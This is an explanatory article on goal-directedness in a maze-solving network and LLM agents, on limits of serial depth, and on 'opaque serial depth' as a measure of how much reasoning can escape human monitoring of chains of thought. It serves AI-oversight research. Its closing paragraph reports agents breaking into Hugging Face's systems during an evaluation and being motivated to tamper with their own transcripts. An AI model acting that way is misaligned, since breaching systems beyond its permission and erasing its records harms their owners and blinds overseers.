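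| Swap "left" and "right" | moves away from the cheese | goes up and left | goes to the wrong place |

Moving the mouse shows whether the policy corrects its course, but not which target it is heading for. Moving the cheese can show the target if the old and new cheese positions require different moves. The timing of the response can also be informative, because a memoryless policy reacts at the next step or not at all, whereas a recurrent network might follow its old plan for a while.

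Blocking the mouse's route to the cheese only makes sense if another route exists. A tree maze has only one path to the cheese, so the experimenters have to open a second when they block the first. If the new wall isn't visible in the image, a deterministic memoryless mouse will keep trying to move toward the cheese by pushing against the wall until the episode ends, because it can't change its approach.

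A failure in this test doesn't prove that the mouse has no goal, because finding the new route may take more lookahead than its network has. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate lack of a goal from lack of ability by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. A mouse that chooses correctly at 95 percent of junctions in separate tests should complete the 20-junction route described earlier about 36 percent of the time. If it completes only 10 percent of its attempts, its ability at junctions doesn't explain all the failures. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

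Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that behavioural measures can determine whether movement is directed at a goal. They argue that such measures have problems when goals are coarse or underspecified, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact.

### A language model in grid worlds

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an analysis of a model's internal activity. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid, with the walls and the goal visible, and had it choose one move at a time. All of its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6 percent were optimal in grids without loops. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model did not tend towards one particular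 corner as the maze network did.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. In a version without a door, where the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The result resembles Barnett's example, although the task never rewarded the model for collecting keys.

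The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from the model's activations what each square contained. It was right for about 70 percent of squares, and its estimates of the model's own position and the goal's were on average less than two squares off. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid decoded by the classifier. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the figure was only 37.4 percent in grids without loops, where the model made the most mistakes, so the explanation works least well there. Overall, the model's moves matched the decoded grids slightly less well than the real ones, at 82.5 percent compared with about 87 percent, probably in part because the classifier made mistakes.

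A second decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder got the next move right 66.5 percent of the time when the activations were recorded after the model wrote out its reasoning. When they were recorded before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about later moves, but not much.

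Redirecting this model was harder than redirecting the maze network. Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choice only when they did it in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. This may be because a transformer can attend to the text of the grid in every layer, so an edit in one layer leaves the original information available to the next. In the maze network, the image enters only at the first layer, and later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on.

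## What does a limit on depth per step show about a system that can act?

The maze network has 15 convolutional layers, and its routes take 40 moves or more. From these two numbers, someone could argue that the network has no goal:

1. The network can do at most 15 steps in sequence before each move.
2. Tracing a route of 40 moves takes more than 15 steps in sequence.
3. So the network doesn't trace the route in one pass.
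4. So it doesn't search.
5. So it has no goal.

The first three lines hold in a weaker form. The last two don't follow from them.

### From depth to goals

The network does a fixed amount of computation per move, but its 15 layers are only one measure of its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations. By that count, a layer with 3×3 filters that read 128 channels has a depth of 13, with one operation to multiply 1,152 numbers by their weights, 11 rounds to add the products and one operation to apply a simple function. Fifteen such layers have a depth of 195, which is enough by this count for 40 rounds of breadth-first search, since these need four operations each, or 160 in total. But 11 of the 13 operations in each layer go into a sum, and the network can't use them for extra rounds of search.

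Whether a route of 40 moves takes more than 15 steps depends on the algorithm. Breadth-first search needs a round per move, but the pointer method described earlier needs only ten rounds for the whole maze. Trained networks can also fit many steps into a layer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a list of elements of A₅, the group of 60 rotations of an icosahedron (a regular solid with 20 faces), and asked for the single rotation with the same effect as the whole list. The order of the rotations matters, so counting them isn't enough. Without writing anything down, networks with two layers tracked the result through about 8 rotations, those with four layers through about 30, and those with eight through about 110. These transformers received the correct running result at every position during training, so the numbers don't transfer to the maze network,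 but they show that networks aren't generally limited to one step per layer.

If both premises hold, the third line follows, but only for mazes that are hard enough. In the terminology of He and colleagues, a task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit gets every input right, average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed share of long inputs, and maximally serial if no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing. Choosing a move in a maze could be serial in only the first and weakest sense, because the required lookahead is often short. It follows at most that in some mazes, the network makes some of its moves without having worked out the whole route.

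This doesn't rule out search. The network could compare partial routes of ten squares before each move, as an agent-centered method does. Some definitions also count searching by moving through the world, and an explorer that marks squares can search a whole maze this way with a network that reads only its own square and its neighbors. The fourth line therefore holds only in the sense that the network doesn't generate and compare complete routes within a single pass when those routes are beyond its reach.

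A system can steer toward a target without searching, as a thermostat does, and the maze network represents the cheese's position internally whether or not it searches. The depth limit is therefore weak evidence about whether the network has a goal. It does limit how the network could pursue one, since the network may be unable to hold a complete plan for reaching the cheese.

### Longer computations pass through the environment

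Because a network's depth is limited, a memoryless policy can compute only so much in the single pass between two actions. Any longer chain of computation has to run through the states of the environment in between, so an observer who records those states has everything the network carried from one step to the next.

In the parity corridor, a list of the lanes the agent has walked in contains every intermediate result. In the million-move run of the Towers of Hanoi, each prompt contained the disk positions that the next call would start from. The mouse leaves a much smaller record. Each of its five actions leads to at most one new position, so a move adds at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Over 40 moves that is at most 93 bits, so 12 bytes can store everything the network passed on to itself during the episode.

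An observer can see intermediate results outside the network only when the problem needs a long chain of steps. A wide network can compute parity in a few rounds without moving, so no intermediate results appear outside it. The observer also has to record the states as they occur, because the agent may later erase a mark that it used.

### Each token as one bounded pass

A language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, works in the same way. It runs its network once to produce a token, adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The software usually keeps some results from earlier passes to save time, but it could recompute them from the text, so they don't lengthen the chain of computation. The text is the model's working memory. Unlike the mouse, which sees only where it is, the model can read everything it has written so far.

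*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with and without this working memory, assuming a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for each number in the network. Without intermediate tokens, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, so it fails at parity on long enough inputs. With T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, whatever the circuit's depth.

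The proof uses one token per gate. Suppose the circuit computes (NOT x₁) AND x₂. The model first writes the value of NOT x₁. In the next pass it reads that token together with x₂ and writes the result of the AND. In a larger circuit, the code that marks each position also specifies the type of the next gate and the two earlier positions that feed it. Attention fetches those two values, and the rest of the network combines them. Once the model has written a value, later passes can read it like any other input, no matter how many gates it took to compute.

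Li and colleagues showed that a transformer that writes only about log n tokens still stays within AC⁰, because a shallow circuit can check all possible chains at once and keep the consistent one. For example, ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 chains.

The advantage of a chain of thought is proved unconditionally only when the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits. If their length can grow like log n, a transformer without a chain can solve every problem in TC⁰, at least with fixed-point numbers. The advantage then depends on the unproven belief that some problems with polynomial-size circuits lie outside TC⁰. The theorem also allows a different transformer for every input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

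*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the computational power of a fixed transformer grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering an input of length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems solvable with about log n bits of memory |
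| about n | among others, everything a finite automaton can do |
| about n² | among others, whether a path joins two places in a directed graph |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

They know of no concrete problem for which log n tokens would help. The last row matches the earlier result for a memoryless policy that can write on a tape in the world, as both the transformer and that policy can simulate a Turing machine for a polynomial number of steps. The transformer needs no separate tape because it reconstructs the tape from the text it has written.

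The upper limits in the table hold for ordinary transformers whose numbers have about log n bits. The constructions that reach these limits also need a slightly generalised normalisation step and an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the positions it selects and ignores the current one. As with Qiao and colleagues' proofs, training might not find the weights these constructions need.

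### Erasing the chain

If the serial work happens in the text, erasing the text should destroy the result, as wiping the floor would for a mouse that relied on marks. He and colleagues proved a version of this for every transformer, regardless of training. If an experimenter replaces the chain with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens, only a fixed number of passes contribute to the answer. Together these passes form a shallow circuit, so the accuracy can't exceed the best that any shallow circuit reaches on the task, which He and colleagues call the task's ceiling.

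For lists of rotations from A₅, the researchers put the ceiling on accuracy at the level of guessing, 1/60 or about 0.0167, plus a term that vanishes for long lists. At log n bits of precision, this result depends on a conjecture, because the task lies in NC¹ and nobody has proved that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. The experiments were consistent with the ceiling. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations, but when the researchers replaced these chains of results, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the networks still scored at most 0.019 without their chains on lists of 32 rotations, compared with 0.709 to 0.804 with them.

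A second theorem shows that no shallow program can produce much the same chains as a successful model. If one could, the program followed by the model's final pass would be a shallow circuit that beat the ceiling, which is impossible. The distance between the program's chains and the model's must therefore be at least the gap between the model's accuracy and the ceiling. If the model is always right on a task with a ceiling of 1/60, the two sets of chains can overlap by at most 1/60 on average.

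One experiment is harder to explain by depth. He and colleagues trained networks to write only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on, and none did better than guessing. But a four-layer network can track about 30 rotations in one pass, so skipping every second result should have been well within its depth. The failure probably comes from training, since the networks that tracked 30 rotations were trained with the correct result at every position.

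The researchers also erased chains in larger models. This lowered the accuracy of openly available reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the final pass could still find the sentence that gave the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them, although 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled chains still contained the answer.

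None of these theorems requires the chain to be understandable to a person. The computation would have to pass through the tokens even if they formed a code.

### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can carry out without passing through an intermediate step that people can read. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all the passes of a run into one circuit and mark the points that count as readable, which always include the system's inputs and outputs. For each marked point, they find the depth of the computation leading to it from other marked points, then take the largest of these depths.

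As with the tiny network described earlier, they settle for an upper bound, calculated from the network as it stands. They work backwards through the operations from each marked point, adding up the depth along every path until they reach another marked point.

For an ordinary language model, every token counts as readable, so the bound covers a single pass. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers. Of these, 22 have a depth of 169 each and let each token draw on only the latest 512 tokens. The other four have a depth of 181 each and let each token draw on up to 32,768. Reading in a token and choosing the next one add 48, for a total of 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

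| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The bound hardly depends on the length of the text, because doubling the length adds only one round to each sum over tokens, or eight steps in total for Gemma 3 1B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates such bounds automatically. It takes seconds instead of hours, but its bounds are about 28 percent higher because it misses some shortcuts.

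Which points count as readable matters far more than these details. If a model passed on unreadable vectors instead of tokens, the depth of every pass would count toward the bound, and a chain of 1,000 steps in Gemma 3 1B would have a bound of about 4.5 million. Likewise, the mouse's opaque depth is one pass of 15 layers if its position counts as readable, but 600 layers over a route of 40 moves if it doesn't.

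The limit on depth can depend heavily on whether people can read a model's intermediate states. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google released in 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens that are still likely. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on depth of 608,016 if nobody can read these intermediate states and 23,571 if people can. The bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model is 21,235, so these are 28.6 and 1.1 times as large. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure is typically about three times too large.

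To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. The model still matched the original on tests of programming, mathematics and science when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 0.03. In answers to 800 user prompts, most tokens above the probability threshold were the final token for that position, a similar token, or one that appeared nearby in the final answer. The eight-token version also kept many tokens without a clear meaning, because late in the process the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are arbitrary.

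Engels and colleagues conclude that the lower figure is reasonable for this model, but caution that the result depends on the model's design and training. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would use the higher figure.

### When does a trace count as readable?

The Redwood proposal, which Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) set out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replaces the question of whether people can read a step with a question about where the step's form comes from. An intermediate step counts as natural-language-rooted if it meets three conditions:

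- Before any further training, the model learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as extra tokens without a human meaning.
- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats the tokens as another type of data, such as an encoding of its own activations.

Training also must not send error signals back through the step, as it does through a network's layers. Ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning, doesn't change a step's status, even if the text becomes garbled. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because it lets a company determine a model's depth before training it. DiffusionGemma's vectors fail the conditions because pretraining gave them no clear human meaning.

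A mouse's position, a text file and a learned code show what each approach requires of an environment.

Anyone can see a mouse's position, and it holds too few bits to hide much in. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a step is readable by asking questions about the system's reasoning, and few of them can be answered from a position. A mouse on a square that leads to both the cheese and the top-right corner could be heading for either. The position also isn't natural-language-rooted, because it doesn't imitate human writing. It would pass under an alternative rule that Sheffield and colleagues discuss, which counts any step that outputs only a few bits.

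If a language model writes notes in plain language to a text file and reads them later, Sheffield and colleagues count each note as a readable step. They also count summaries of earlier work and text messages between agents, so by this measure a long project has the same depth as one pass. This doesn't establish whether the notes contain the reasoning the model relies on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the text with a paraphrase and checking whether the model does as well as before. If it does much worse, it may have been using something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although a paraphrase can also disrupt a model for harmless reasons.

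Peshkin and colleagues' cart learned to use one bit of memory that had no meaning before training. An observer could work out what the bit meant by watching the cart, because it sets the bit in one place and clears it in another. If each of 337 squares could hold a mark, there would be too many patterns to decode this way. For language models, Sheffield and colleagues treat a chain of newly invented tokens as opaque, so each step adds the depth of another pass. Stored activations are also opaque. If a model can read them, compute and write them back without limit, the number of its layers and the length of its text no longer bound the depth.

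Sheffield and colleagues leave the environment out of their depth calculation, so if a model uses a computer, the computer's steps aren't counted. That is sensible for comparing models, but it misses computation that agents do by acting. An agent can write and run a short program, and an observer can read the program and its output without seeing the millions of steps in between.

### Readable steps and actual computation

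An observer can read every intermediate step without understanding how the system got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency (understanding the intermediate states) from algorithmic transparency (being able to reconstruct the process from them). Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose text changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Both versions are clear, but neither contains the reason for the change. Similarly, a recording of a mouse's route doesn't show what the mouse was responding to, and Mini and colleagues had to move the cheese and edit the network to find out.

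Ordinary chains of thought often do better because models learn from text in which people explain their reasoning, not because of the limit on depth. Sheffield and colleagues report that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It is unclear how much of the difference in monitorability comes from depth.

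Upper bounds on depth also overstate what a system computes. The bound depends on what counts as one operation. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490 because they count any function of two 32-bit values as one operation, which merges several simpler ones. They therefore recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, calculated the same way.

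A high bound can come from operations that have nothing to do with reasoning. In the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly normalises 16 numbers, adding 100 steps each time. These 12,200 steps make up most of the bound, although the procedure has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

A deep network may not use the depth it has. He and colleagues described rotations from A₅ in words to Qwen3-32B, a language model far deeper than their eight-layer networks. On lists of four rotations, it was right 62 percent of the time with its chain of thought and at most 3 percent without it, while an eight-layer network trained for the task tracked about 110 rotations. Training can also fail to find a shallow solution that exists. For another group of 60 elements, shallow circuits can solve the task perfectly,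 but small transformers trained without a chain reached only 25 percent accuracy on lists of 128.

A low bound is therefore more informative than a high one, because it rules out long hidden chains of computation, while a high bound only leaves them possible. Even with a low bound, a network may be able to reach a harmful decision in a few steps or may have learned it during training.

For a system that acts, a limit on depth per step is useful only if someone keeps a record of the steps. Sheffield and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Drawing on an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, they report that the agents were motivated to tamper with their own transcripts. If a system can erase the marks it makes as it works, an observer who arrives afterwards can't tell what it computed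 with them.
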